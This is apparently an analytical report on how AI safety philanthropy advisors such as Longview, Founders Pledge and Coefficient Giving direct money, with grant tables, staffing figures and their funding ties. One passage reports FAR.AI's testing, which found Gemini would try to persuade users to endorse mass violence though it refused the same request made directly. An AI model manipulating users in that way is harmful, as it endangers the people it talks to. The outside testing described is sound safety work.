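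Longview closed the fund because running it well took sustained attention and Longview's strength lay in advising major donors, according to the notice in Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*. It pointed small donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, which it said it had not evaluated in depth. That fund had given money to the Emerging Challenges Fund. The decision makes financial sense, since four years of the public fund's grants came to about 5% of what Longview directed in 2025. But it also ended the public reports that showed outsiders how Longview chose grants, with a final one planned for late 2026.

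### What the money has paid for

Longview Philanthropy names the recipients of its public fund's grants in its reports. In 2024, it listed $733,000 for six European civil society groups working on the EU's AI Act, more than half of that year's total. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in government, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which advises on AI and biosecurity policy, each received $150,000. The Pacific Forum received $50,000 for unofficial talks between the United States and China, and the Council on Strategic Risks received $210,000 for work on non-nuclear deterrence. The fund made six grants in 2025, for policy work in the United States and Europe and for research on what AI systems can do, including whether they could help someone misuse biology.

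For its larger private grants, Longview tends to name the areas of work but not the recipients. In November 2025, it highlighted its AI team's results for the year in three areas: US policy advocacy, hardware-enabled mechanisms and digital sentience.

Longview described US policy advocacy as an underfunded priority. By June 2026 it had made US AI policy one of its main programmes and was trying to hire up to three more grantmakers for it, preferably in Washington. The new hires would build contacts across the political spectrum and study questions such as export controls, audits of AI models and state laws.

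Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of AI chips that could help verify where the chips are or what people are using them for. A government might use them to enforce an export ban or check that another country is keeping an agreement. Longview put out a call for proposals in 2025, and by November 2026 it had two staff members working on ways to verify how people use computing power.

Digital sentience is the possibility that AI systems might be conscious or have experiences that matter morally. It is at the edge of AI safety because much of the research concerns harm to AI systems rather than harm from them. In 2025 Longview hosted a group of funders with the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. *Digital sentience funding opportunities* lists what they offered, which included research fellowships, career-change fellowships and grants for applied projects. Longview also opened a private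 Digital Sentience Fund, since renamed the Digital Minds Fund. Longview held another round in 2026, and its *Request for Proposals* also covered the legal position of AI systems and how society might respond to them. Applications closed on 24 July.

At least one supporter of Longview's other work has questioned this choice. When Longview advertised its funds in November 2025, a commenter endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but not the digital sentience fund. The commenter expected the latter to attract people who study whether today's systems are conscious, but thought the important question was what kinds of digital minds will exist in vast numbers in the far future. The commenter held this view only weakly and was judging the grants the fund seemed likely to make. The fund's manager replied that the fund also aimed to influence the long-term future, and that broad research and field-building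 were among the best ways to do so.

Longview's work on digital sentience and chip mechanisms is the best evidence that it does more than top up other funders' grants. In both fields it announced what it wanted to fund and invited applications, so it could find projects that no funder had already identified. It calls this active grantmaking and planned to do more of it in 2026. Its staff look for a gap, then either encourage an existing organisation to start a team or recruit someone to found a new organisation. A donor who funds such a project can add something new to the field, though Longview has usually chosen the gap.

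### How fast it is growing

Across all its work, Longview directed about $100 million in its first seven years, from 2018 to 2024, and more than $70 million in 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Business Operations Analyst/Associate*, a job advertisement from spring 2026. More than $60 million of the 2025 money went to AI safety, according to Longview Philanthropy's *People Operations Associate* (2026). The rest probably went mostly to nuclear weapons policy.

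The running total on Longview's website grew by $177 million in roughly the first half of 2026, nearly three times what Longview directed to AI safety in all of 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* based its estimate for the year on this total. The total almost certainly counts only AI, since it started the year at $89 million, when Longview's total for all causes was already more than $166 million. In January Longview expected to move more than $100 million in 2026, and by spring it was aiming for about $200 million.

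The *Bulletin*'s estimate of $350 million for the year assumes that the second half matched the first, which is far from certain. Longview wrote in *Head of Development Operations* that it works with people who make seven-, eight- and nine-figure gifts, and one nine-figure gift could account for most of the rise. Longview's totals also combine money it paid out itself with money donors gave on its advice. Some of those donors would surely have given to AI safety without Longview, perhaps to the same groups.

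Longview's AI team has grown more slowly than the money it moves. It had two AI grantmakers in early 2025 and six at the start of 2026, and in November its website listed ten people in AI grantmaking. By the *Bulletin*'s estimates, which count 13 AI staff at Longview, each would move about $27 million in 2026, compared with $14 million each at Coefficient. Longview's grantmakers therefore either make larger grants or have less time for each million dollars.

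Longview may have ruled out some of the richest new donors. In November 2026, the month Anthropic listed its shares, Longview seems to have added a statement on independence to its website. The statement says it does not accept donations from frontier AI companies, their founders or board members, or foundations those people control. Anthropic's seven co-founders therefore cannot give to Longview. The statement doesn't mention ordinary employees or say whether Longview would advise a co-founder who gave directly to the grantees.

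## How Founders Pledge directs entrepreneurs' money to AI safety

Founders Pledge recruits many of its donors before they have any money to give. Most people who approach Coefficient or Longview are already rich, but an entrepreneur can join Founders Pledge while her company is still raising its first round of investment. She promises a share of whatever she makes from selling her stake and chooses the charities later. Y Combinator, which invests in young startups, recommended the scheme to the founders it backs for this reason.

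The early start gives members time to plan. In *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* (2026), Nick Allardice, who runs the charity GiveDirectly, and Founders Pledge founder David Goldberg describe how people react when the money arrives and they have no plan. Some go back to work and let the chance to give pass, while others give to the first credible organisation with a good pitch.

### What a member promises

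Members who pledge future earnings must promise at least 5%, and the average is over 10%, according to Founders Pledge's *FAQ*. A founder who has pledged 10% and makes $20 million from the sale of her company should give $2 million. She can also choose a higher rate above a threshold. If she pledged 10% of the first $10 million and 50% of the rest, she would give $6 million from the same sale. If the company fails or she never sells her shares, the pledge lapses.

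It is unclear how far the pledge legally binds members. CharityJob's *About Founders Pledge*, an older description, called it "legally binding". Founders Pledge now calls it a personal commitment and offers to act as the member's "accountability partner". Members can stay anonymous, so some would not face public embarrassment if they failed to pay.

More than 2,300 members have pledged over $13.6 billion and given $1.9 billion, according to Founders Pledge's *Support our mission*. Many of them haven't sold their companies yet, so we can't tell from the difference between the two sums how many have broken their pledges.

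### How free members are to ignore the research

A member can give to any nonprofit in the world, including one she sets up herself. Some donations to advocacy groups count towards the pledge, so she could fulfil part of it by supporting a group that lobbies for an AI safety bill. Donations to parties and candidates don't count, even if the candidate sponsored the bill.

She doesn't have to take any advice either. In *The top five reasons why founders hesitate to pledge*, Hoble assures founders that the research and support are there "only if and when you want it". Signing takes two minutes, and some members check in only once a year. Founders Pledge advised 254 members and their families in 2025, about one member in nine.

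Members can keep their money in a donor-advised fund run by Founders Pledge, although Goldberg has criticised such accounts for letting donations sit idle. The fees slightly favour Founders Pledge's own recommendations, but few donors would change their minds about a $100,000 gift over the difference. Under the US terms in Founders Pledge's *Give more, better* (2026), a member with $1 million in an account that offers investments pays $3,750 a year, plus $35 for each grant. Founders Pledge waives the $35 and reduces the annual charge when the member gives to its recommended charities or its own funds.

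Advice can also lead a member away from the recommended list. Gal Podjarny recalls that the staff's questions helped the family realise how closely they wanted to work on projects themselves, so they set up their own foundation.

The totals suggest that members have often used this freedom. Founders Pledge's *Impact Summary* (2026) reports that they had moved more than $1.7 billion to charity by March 2026. Grants to the organisation's recommendations, including gifts from the wider public, came to about $493 million, less than 30% of that sum. In 2025, though, $196 million went to the recommendations, compared with almost $298 million that members granted to charities of all kinds. Either members now rely more on the research, or a few large donors who rely on it now supply more of the money. There is some evidence for the second explanation. According to Founders Pledge's *$178M Over Six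 Years*, one anonymous donor has made very large gifts to the climate fund three years in a row, most recently $60 million.

### Where the money goes

Founders Pledge counted $323 million in grants to its recommendations across all causes in its first ten years, up to March 2025 (*Impact summary*, 2025). A year later the total had reached $493 million.

AI safety received very little of this. Hannah Yang, who handles communications for the research team, described ten of the largest grants in 2025. They included $8 million for a programme that teaches African children to read and do arithmetic, and $5 million for journalists who investigate corruption. Three of the ten concerned catastrophic risks. The closest to AI safety was a $1.86 million grant to launch a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies new military technologies, including AI.

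Researchers at Founders Pledge choose its priorities, and members decide whether to fund them. A colleague who shared Yang's post on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted to correct the idea that members' interests drive the organisation's work. So far members have been much keener on climate change than on AI. Founders Pledge granted $38.8 million from its climate fund in 2025, about 23 times as much as from the fund that covers AI.

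### The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund

Founders Pledge makes its AI grants mainly through the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which also covers nuclear war, engineered pathogens and conflict between great powers. Anyone can contribute to the fund, and other donations cover its management costs. The programme's page lists three staff for all these subjects. One of them, Sammy Martin, has a master's degree in AI and wrote the account of the 2026 AI grants.

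According to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, the team believes that the world can't handle powerful new technologies safely unless the great powers cooperate. So it has spent much of its money on backchannel diplomacy, in which former officials and experts from rival countries talk unofficially. Philanthropists spend only $1 million to $4 million a year on such talks involving the United States, so even a small fund can be among the largest supporters.

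Diplomacy shaped the fund's AI grants too. The fund made ten grants in 2025, worth $1.68 million in total. Judging by the descriptions in Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*, at least seven of them, worth about $990,000, dealt wholly or partly with AI. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, received $250,000 for talks on AI between experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The three Asian partners control much of the production of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, so any agreement on AI would need their help. Another $200,000 went to INHR, which runs unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. The fund also gave $100,000 to the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI.

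When assessing a grant, the staff consider whether the work would go ahead without it, whether the organisation is strong and whether the project could do harm. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* also lists funding gaps and brief political opportunities among the criteria. Sometimes the staff help create a project. They worked with the nuclear expert Jeffrey Lewis on a proposal to study how a nuclear war might be stopped once it had begun, then gave $400,000 for the research.

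Founders Pledge says it can act where the largest funders are too slow, too constrained by politics or too closely tied to particular people. It calls its independence "a strategic asset", although Coefficient gave it a $4 million grant and it co-founded a nuclear funding consortium with Longview. Like Longview, it looks for gaps that bigger funders leave, so Coefficient's decisions still influence what it funds.

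### Five AI grants in 2026

In the first half of 2026, the fund's AI work moved from diplomacy towards AI model testing and the politics of regulation. The table lists the five grants in Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

| Grantee | Amount | Part that came directly from members | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | $100,000 | Tests of whether AI models manipulate people |
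| Apart Research | $200,000 | $100,000 | A team to produce measures of manipulation for the EU |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | None | A public dashboard of test results |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | None | Polling and press work on Britain's AI safety policy |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | None | Coordination groups for about 130 organisations |

The grants total $1.16 million. Members gave $200,000 of this directly, so the fund paid about $960,000. The fund's grant list has a slightly lower figure for Future Matters, $295,960, perhaps because of exchange rates, as the group is based in Berlin.

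Nearly two-thirds of the money was for testing. Founders Pledge argues that governments are gaining the authority to test advanced AI models faster than they are gaining the staff and methods to do it. The EU's AI Office was due to receive binding powers over the developers of these models on 2 August 2026. In June, President Trump ordered the US government to check new models before release for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The agencies involved are small and rely on outside experts, who need funding.

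Manipulation was the fund's main concern. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, had found that Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused when researchers made the same request directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests and cut the rate at which Gemini complied by more than 50 percentage points. This is good evidence that outside testing can change a company's product. FAR.AI is using the grant to develop tests for a group that advises the AI Office on manipulation, and Apart Research is running a six-month task force on the same problem.

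The fund dates these grants to June 2026, which left both groups at most nine weeks before the AI Office's powers were due to begin. Apart may have started its six-month project before the money came, but if the project needed the grant, it could hardly have finished by August. The tests could still help the office later, since its powers don't expire.

Two laboratories can run the same test on the same model and get different scores because they set the test up differently and don't record how. The EvalEval Coalition, which has 400 members, designed a standard format for recording results, and the US government's testing body, CAISI, has adopted it. The $63,000 pays for a website where officials and researchers can compare the results.

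Founders Pledge hoped the other two grants would make institutions more durable. It feared that weakened political support might lead Britain to dismantle its AI Security Institute, which tests models before release. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which Longview's public fund had also supported, is using its new grant to survey public opinion and get stories into the press. Founders Pledge reasons that defending the institute now costs far less than rebuilding it later. That is plausible, but it would be hard to tell afterwards whether the polling and press coverage had saved the institute.

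Future Matters runs groups in which AI policy and biosecurity organisations share information and plan together. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that can break into computer networks on its own, dozens of these organisations each had to work out what had happened and whether to respond. Founders Pledge says they duplicated work, missed opportunities and contradicted each other in public. It wants them to meet the next big release "as one effort rather than as 130 separate ones". Coordinating would save time, but some of the contradictions may have been real disagreements that newcomers to the field would have benefited from hearing.

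### A small fund that can bring in new donors

The five grants total less than one average AI safety grant from Coefficient. Over roughly the same six months, Longview's running total grew by about 150 times the combined value of those grants. Founders Pledge may have directed more money than the five grants, because members can give to AI groups without using the fund, and Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* omits some recipients for confidentiality. Even so, its direct effect on AI safety budgets is probably small.

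Founders Pledge may have more influence through the people it introduces to AI safety. A founder might join because she cares about climate change or wants help with her taxes, then hear about AI risk from an advisor or at one of the 26 events the organisation held in 2025. Some members already work in the AI industry. Founders Pledge's *Our members* lists Anton Osika, who co-founded Lovable, a company that uses AI to build software. If one such member later gave $10 million to AI safety, that would be more than eight times the combined value of the five grants.

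Members have given on that scale to other catastrophic risks. In 2023 and 2024, the fund's staff advised outside donors on three grants for biosecurity and nuclear diplomacy, totaling $5.7 million. The fund itself granted only $3.6 million from its launch to the end of 2025. The amount in the fund is therefore a poor guide to how much its researchers can persuade people to give.

Donors gave $10.8 million to the whole catastrophic risks programme in 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*. That was an increase of 277%, which implies about $2.9 million in 2024. The fund received $8.3 million of the 2025 total, three-quarters of everything it had raised since it began. Much of the money arrived late in the year, and the fund still held nearly $7.5 million in early December. The five AI grants used about an eighth of that.

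This growth is limited evidence of wider support for AI safety, because the figures include gifts for nuclear and biological risks, and a few large cheques could explain most of the increase. The figures also don't track individual donors over time, so they don't show whether a founder who starts with a small gift to the fund later makes a large one to a research group.

A few members have described a change of mind. Jean-Baptiste Rudelle, an entrepreneur, gave the rise of advanced AI as one of two reasons for supporting the fund. Erik Byrenius, a founding partner of the investment firm Mudcake, used to prefer charities with proven short-term results. He credits Founders Pledge with showing him the value of riskier projects, and now gives the way a venture investor would.

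## Money, staff and information that link the advisors to the incumbent

Coefficient has helped fund Founders Pledge since 2016 and has given Longview more. Neither organisation charges donors for advice, so both need other funding to pay the staff who give it. The advisors also share board members and donors and talk privately about grantees, and Longview and Founders Pledge have chosen nuclear grants together. Any of these links could make recommendations more alike, but the links alone don't show that this has happened.

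### What Coefficient has paid

In November 2025, Coefficient's grants database had ten entries under *Longview Philanthropy*, worth $22.3 million. The list for Founders Pledge, which still used Coefficient's former name, Open Philanthropy, had six entries worth $11.3 million. It left out a $4 million grant from March 2025 that appears in Good Ventures' *Founders Pledge — General Support (2025)*, so the true total was at least $15.3 million. The Longview list may have similar gaps.

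| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Longview | Running costs, October 2024 | $15,961,273 |
| Longview | Running costs, December 2023 | $4,020,258 |
| Longview | AI policy project with the OECD | $770,076 |
| Longview | Free research and education on giving | $595,426 |
| Longview | Nuclear security grantmaking, April 2022 | $500,000 |
| Longview | Two events on far-UVC light, which can kill airborne germs | $225,000 |
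| Longview | Support for two researchers | $122,057 |
| Longview | Early work on a film | $57,500 |
| Founders Pledge | General support, 2016 | $1,032,947 |
| Founders Pledge | General support, 2018 | $5,222,653 |
| Founders Pledge | General support, 2020 | $1,500,000 |
| Founders Pledge | General support, 2021 | $1,000,000 |
| Founders Pledge | General support, 2023 | $2,250,000 |
| Founders Pledge | Multiplier Initiative | $250,000 |
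| Founders Pledge | General support, 2025 | $4,000,000 |

Some sources give a lower figure for Longview, about $3.3 million. It seems to come from an earlier version of the December 2023 entry, in which Open Philanthropy counted three grants for running costs. Good Ventures' *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (2023)* lists four, worth $4.0 million, and notes a change to the amount in August 2024. The $3.3 million is therefore probably already included in the total.

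Coefficient's 2025 grant to Founders Pledge covers two years, so it supplies about $2 million a year. That is about 17% of the $11.6 million Founders Pledge spent on its operations in 2025, an unaudited figure from its *Unlocking extraordinary impact*. Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024) gives unrestricted spending, which is roughly its running costs, of £6.7 million in 2023 and £7.3 million in 2024. Coefficient's 2023 grant, which also covered two years, would have paid for about an eighth of that.

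Founders Pledge could probably survive without this money, since at the end of 2024 it had enough cash for 19 months of operations. Outside funders, of which Coefficient was only one, supplied 47% of its operating income that year. Its trustees worry about this reliance and listed a sudden loss of donors' support among the main risks.

Longview's dependence is harder to measure. Companies House's *Filing history for LONGVIEW INC. LTD (14444004)* shows that its British arm filed micro-company accounts for 2023, and such accounts give little detail. A charity directory's profile, *Longview Philanthropy USA Inc*, lists the American arm's annual revenue as $10.0 million but doesn't give the year, and the figure may include money that Longview passed on to grantees.

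Staff numbers give a rough estimate of Longview Philanthropy's operating costs. Its website lists about 35 employees. If each cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $7 million, and the October 2024 grant alone would cover more than two years. Longview had a smaller team when it received the money, so the grant could have lasted longer. Coefficient Giving is probably one of Longview's largest sources of operating money and may well be the largest. The biggest grant came when Longview was six years old, although Coefficient described its funding of Longview as early support in its relaunch essay.

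GiveWell, which has an even closer relationship with Coefficient, says it caps support from Coefficient and Good Ventures at 20% of its operating expenses (GiveWell 2017, last updated December 2025). Founders Pledge is currently below that level. Longview's statement on independence has no such cap, so a single foundation could pay for most of its staff.

### How a grant could affect advice

Most of the money was general support, which an advisor can spend as it sees fit. An advisor that hopes for a renewal might still hesitate to send donors to groups that Coefficient considers weak.

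Coefficient pays attention to where an advisor's donors give. When it renewed its support for Founders Pledge in 2018, it noted that members had given a large percentage of their donations to organisations with an evidence-based approach, according to Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2018)*. It also noted that Founders Pledge had expanded less in Europe than expected, but hoped the money would let staff spend less time fundraising and more time recruiting and advising entrepreneurs.

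Coefficient's Effective Giving and Careers Fund, which covers the 2023 and 2025 grants, now uses a more formal test. In a review of the fund's work, Coefficient estimated how much money the fund's grantees had moved for each dollar they cost, then adjusted the result for quality and for whether donors would have given anyway. If Coefficient's staff judge the quality, an advisor scores better by sending money where Coefficient would have sent it. But the fund's work on giving concentrates on global health, so the test would push Founders Pledge towards health charities more than towards any particular AI safety group. Longview's operating grants came from a different programme, which builds up the community of people working on catastrophic risks.

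Coefficient's influence is easier to see in the grants for specific work. According to Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking*, the $500,000 in April 2022 paid for two years of nuclear grantmaking by Carl Robichaud, who now directs Longview's nuclear programme. Open Philanthropy also paid Longview to work with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, on policies to reduce existential risk from AI. In both cases Coefficient helped decide what Longview could afford to work on, though Robichaud would still have recommended the nuclear grantees.

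Coefficient may also have funded advisors because they already agreed with it. It classed its 2018 grant to Founders Pledge as support for effective altruism, so it was looking for advisors who already compared causes much as it did. Their recommendations might have resembled Coefficient's even without its money. A grant could then matter mainly by helping like-minded advisors grow faster than others, rather than by changing their views.

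### Shared board members and donors

According to published biographies, a few people have roles at more than one of these organisations. Luke Ding, an investor and philanthropist, sits on Longview's three-person advisory board, and is presumably the same Luke Ding who is a trustee of Founders Pledge and helps to fund its operations. Anna McKelvey, who makes grants through one of the partners in Coefficient's lead fund, appears to have been a Founders Pledge trustee since January 2024.

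Founders Pledge's trustees set strategy and approve the budget. Either they or senior staff approve each grant, depending on its size and risk. A trustee could therefore pass on a good or bad opinion of an organisation, but much of the work of finding and checking AI grants happens below board level. Longview doesn't say what its advisory board does. The legal boards look more separate. An earlier version of Longview Philanthropy's *Organisational Structure* named seven directors across its British and American arms, and none of them was a Founders Pledge trustee in 2024.

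GiveWell and Coefficient have much more overlap in their leadership. Cari Tuna chairs Coefficient and sits on GiveWell's board, while Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, sits on Coefficient's board. The two organisations have kept separate staff and finances since 2017, and GiveWell discloses the overlap on its website.

Moves by grantmakers are harder to trace. James Snowden brought his experience working on lead exposure from GiveWell to Coefficient, but that was in global health. Longview's website describes the current work of its ten AI grantmakers but not their previous jobs. The published record is therefore not enough to show that the same AI grantmakers move among the three advisors, although in such a small field some of them have surely worked together.

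The advisors also have donors in common. Jaan Tallinn, whose money shaped AI safety long before the new donors arrived, gives at least $5,000 a year towards Founders Pledge's operations. Founders Pledge separately lists the Livelihood Impact Fund, a partner in several of Coefficient's programmes, as a supporting foundation, but gives no amount. These ties show that the advisors belong to the same networks, but they are little evidence of who gets a grant.

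### How a doubt travels

Private conversations could affect recommendations more directly than an operating grant. Coefficient Giving doesn't publish its assessments of individual grantees, but in the comments on its review, a Coefficient staff member said the team had discussed specific grantees with interested donors many times and was always happy to do so. The exchange was about groups that raise money for effective charities, but a donor considering an AI safety grant would have at least as much reason to ask.

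Suppose a research group asks Coefficient for $2 million. A former colleague tells the grantmaker that the group's director is hard to work with, and Coefficient declines. The group then applies to Longview, whose staff always ask how competent the key people are. Longview calls Coefficient and hears about the director. Founders Pledge calls both. Three advisors now doubt the group because of one former colleague's opinion. A good reference can spread in the same way and make it look as though three teams have checked the group.

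Advisors who rely on the same reference can all make the same mistake. If each of three advisors wrongly rejects a good group one time in five, and their mistakes are independent, all three will reject it less than one time in a hundred. If they all rely on a single reference that is wrong one time in five, all three will reject it one time in five. Shared references are also very useful, because donors can learn about misconduct that nobody wants to put in writing, and small charities don't have to answer the same questions three times. The advisors can keep most of these benefits if they pass on the source of a doubt along with the doubt.

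Outsiders can also misread a partial grant from Coefficient as a sign of doubt. A commenter on the review described talking to people who assumed that, if Coefficient had funded only part of an organisation's budget, further donations to it would achieve little. Coefficient often leaves part of a budget unfunded to encourage groups to find other donors. Its staff member replied that a partial grant was not a sign of doubt, because Coefficient judges a group on its full planned budget.

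Another commenter pointed out that a good average return can hide poor returns on the last dollars spent. If the first 80% of a budget raises ten dollars for each dollar spent, the next 10% raises nothing and the last 10% loses a dollar for each dollar spent, the budget still raises an average of $7.90 per dollar. The first commenter answered that later spending can be the most productive, for instance when a group has already paid for an expensive website and only needs to attract visitors. Either could be true, and a new donor who hears only that Coefficient gave half can't tell which applies. Coefficient's policy of keeping its assessments private makes the mistake more likely.

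A refusal by Good Ventures doesn't have to count against a group. Coefficient's staff could explain why Good Ventures turned down the conservative AI policy groups and add their own good opinion of the groups. A group that the staff thought weak would not get this help.

Coefficient Giving also refers donors to Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, even though it now competes with Longview for some of the same donors. It said in its relaunch essay that it had advised outside donors on funds that other advisors host. A referral gives the donor access to other grantmakers, who may disagree with Coefficient. But Coefficient has paid some of Longview's costs and may have discussed the same grantees with Longview's staff, which matters to a donor who goes there for a second opinion.

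### Choosing nuclear grants together

The best-documented case of joint selection comes from outside AI safety. In 2025 Founders Pledge and Longview set up the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with PAX sapiens and Carnegie. The four funders believed that many promising projects needed more money than any one of them could provide. Founders Pledge reports that the consortium's first open call drew nearly 500 applications, from which it chose 12 projects to receive $5.44 million in total. The Global Challenges Foundation joined later, and the partners planned a second call for spring 2026.

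One of the winners was Inter Mediate, whose staff include former diplomats and senior UN officials. It wanted to bring together nuclear experts from pairs of rival countries. The members shared the cost, and Founders Pledge's catastrophic risks fund paid about $40,000.

Here, unlike in the case of the shared board members, the advisors clearly influenced each other's grants, because they reviewed the same pool of applicants and backed the same list of winners. A single rejection may therefore end an applicant's chance with four funders at once. Founders Pledge doesn't say how the members settled disagreements, or whether a member could still fund a project that the others had turned down.

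The open call probably also widened the search. Advisors relying on their own contacts were unlikely to find 500 projects, and groups could apply without knowing any of the four funders. Joint selection can therefore bring in newcomers, even though it reduces the number of separate judgments at the final stage.

The consortium is still a small part of Founders Pledge's work. Founders Pledge's catastrophic risks fund supported ten groups in 2025, and one of them, Inter Mediate, received about 2% of the money. Coefficient is not a named member of the consortium, although it has paid operating costs at both Longview and Founders Pledge and helped fund Longview's nuclear grantmaking. No comparable arrangement is documented for AI safety grants. Longview and Founders Pledge each publish their own process for those grants and make their own choices.

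### How independent are the advisors?

Coefficient has described the advice from Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund as independent and welcomed it. That is encouraging but weak evidence of their independence, because a funder has good reason to speak well of the advisors it supports. It is more persuasive that Coefficient has given Longview millions of dollars in general support, which Longview can use to recommend grants Coefficient would not make.

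The organisations are also legally separate. Longview Philanthropy's *Organizational Structure* describes an American public charity with a British subsidiary, and Founders Pledge is a British charity with subsidiaries in the United States and Germany. Each has its own board and legal duties, so Coefficient can't order either to make a grant. But legal separation doesn't prevent deference, which company registers wouldn't record. For example, a junior grantmaker at Longview may quietly drop a project after hearing that Coefficient's larger team has rejected it.

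Longview's rule that donors cannot direct its evaluations should stop Coefficient from demanding a particular result, assuming that Longview applies the rule to the funders of its own operations as well as to the people it advises. The rule doesn't stop Longview's staff from asking Coefficient for its views or being persuaded by them, and they could hardly aim to fund what the largest donors leave out without asking. Longview promised in the appeal for its public fund that its grantmakers would follow the funding landscape "in real time".

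That aim should sometimes produce different grants from Coefficient's, and Longview's calls for proposals on digital minds and chip mechanisms suggest that it does. But comparing lists of grantees wouldn't prove whether Coefficient had influenced an advisor, since two careful teams can reach the same conclusion separately, and Coefficient could have suggested the gaps that the advisor fills.

Dated records of decisions would be much better evidence. If Longview's staff rated a project highly, spoke to Coefficient and then dropped it, the notes would show whether they had learned a new fact or just deferred to Coefficient. Neither organisation publishes such notes. Renewal decisions could also be useful evidence. Founders Pledge's $4 million grant runs only to the end of 2026 (Founders Pledge, 2025), so Coefficient must decide whether to renew it just before many Anthropic employees can first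 sell their shares. In 2018 Coefficient published its reasons, including its view of where members had given. A similar explanation this time would show whether it still considers an advisor's choice of grantees when deciding whether to fund that advisor.

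## Why recommendations favour what already has funding

Even advisors with no ties to Coefficient or to each other would have good reasons to recommend groups that already have funding. Advisors are short of staff, and evaluating an unfamiliar group takes far longer than renewing a grant. Many established grantees also need a second large funder before their first can give them more. When advisors do back a new organisation, it is often one they helped create to fill a gap they had already identified.

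### Too few people to check strangers

Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, advertised for more AI grantmakers in May 2026. He wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that most of the money depended on a tiny number of advisors who could find and check recipients. He expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he expected the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

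A full-time year has about 2,000 working hours, so this grantmaker would move between $15,000 and $50,000 an hour. Suppose she can renew a $5 million grant in 20 hours because she knows the managers and has followed their work for years. A group she has never met asks for $500,000, and she needs 100 hours to read its research, call referees and question its plans. She would move $250,000 an hour by working on the renewal and $5,000 an hour by working on the new grant. If she worries most about leaving money unspent, she will do the renewal first, even if the new group would achieve several times as much per dollar.

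In the comments on the post, another Coefficient grantmaker confirmed that staff make some renewals very quickly but spend longer on others because they help the grantee hire people or rethink its strategy. Creating a new organisation to fund takes especially long, and Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals so that staff could spend more time on it. That may have been the best use of limited staff time, but groups that nobody at Coefficient knew lost one way to apply for funding.

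A known grantee is also easier to explain to a donor. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose main funder is Coefficient, AI safety grantmakers mostly rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. Donors usually know the field less well than the grantmaker, so they need an especially clear case. That case is easier to make for a group with five years of published work. An unknown group has less to show, and a donor may wonder why nobody has funded it yet. 80,000 Hours warns that some proposals are still available because other funders had good reasons to turn them down. A busy grantmaker may skip such a proposal rather than spend a week finding out what those reasons were, perhaps from the funders themselves.

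Some readers of Muehlhauser's post doubted the shortage. One commenter, who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, said that Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each use another $10 million. The fund hires people like this commenter for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to such groups. The commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient could do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop.

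Muehlhauser answered that a group can perform well and still have a gap in its budget, for several reasons:

- It wants more varied funders, and money from outside Coefficient is harder to find.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
- It has only recently found a way to spend more, and Coefficient can't recheck every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting for someone at Coefficient to have time to consider a renewal or expansion.

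Sometimes, he added, the group has just won a large grant and the news hasn't spread.

A donor who fills one of these gaps may do a lot of good, particularly if the group is only waiting its turn for funding, but she will be adding to the budget of an established grantee. The five groups were named by a sceptic who thought that good grants were easy to find, but another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of them, most within the previous year.

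A different commenter tried to measure the shortage of grantmakers, reasoning that if about 1,400 people work on AI safety and 50 make grants, each grantmaker has only 28 people to look after, or about three ten-person organisations. The Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that it was better to count everyone who could work in the field if someone funded them. The commenter wasn't convinced. Both may be right, since 50 people could be enough to renew grants to every existing group but far too few to find new ones.

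Coefficient has since tried to get more done with its staff. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 Coefficient committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025. It has also made much larger grants to groups it knows. Two grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood. Another two recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. That is more than double what Coefficient had given Epoch AI in the previous four years. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists at least five Coefficient grants between March 2025 and October 2026. The latest, for $22.7 million, is probably the first year of the $68 million renewal.

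Quicker decisions can also help newcomers. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation, so that he could start an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, so Coefficient hardly needed to check his ability. Few new groups have a comparable credential. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, was a student side project when it received $250,000 in 2019, and Coefficient now counts it among its most important grantees. An advisor who spends nearly all her time on renewals will probably miss the next group like it without anyone noticing.

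### When one donor unlocks another's money

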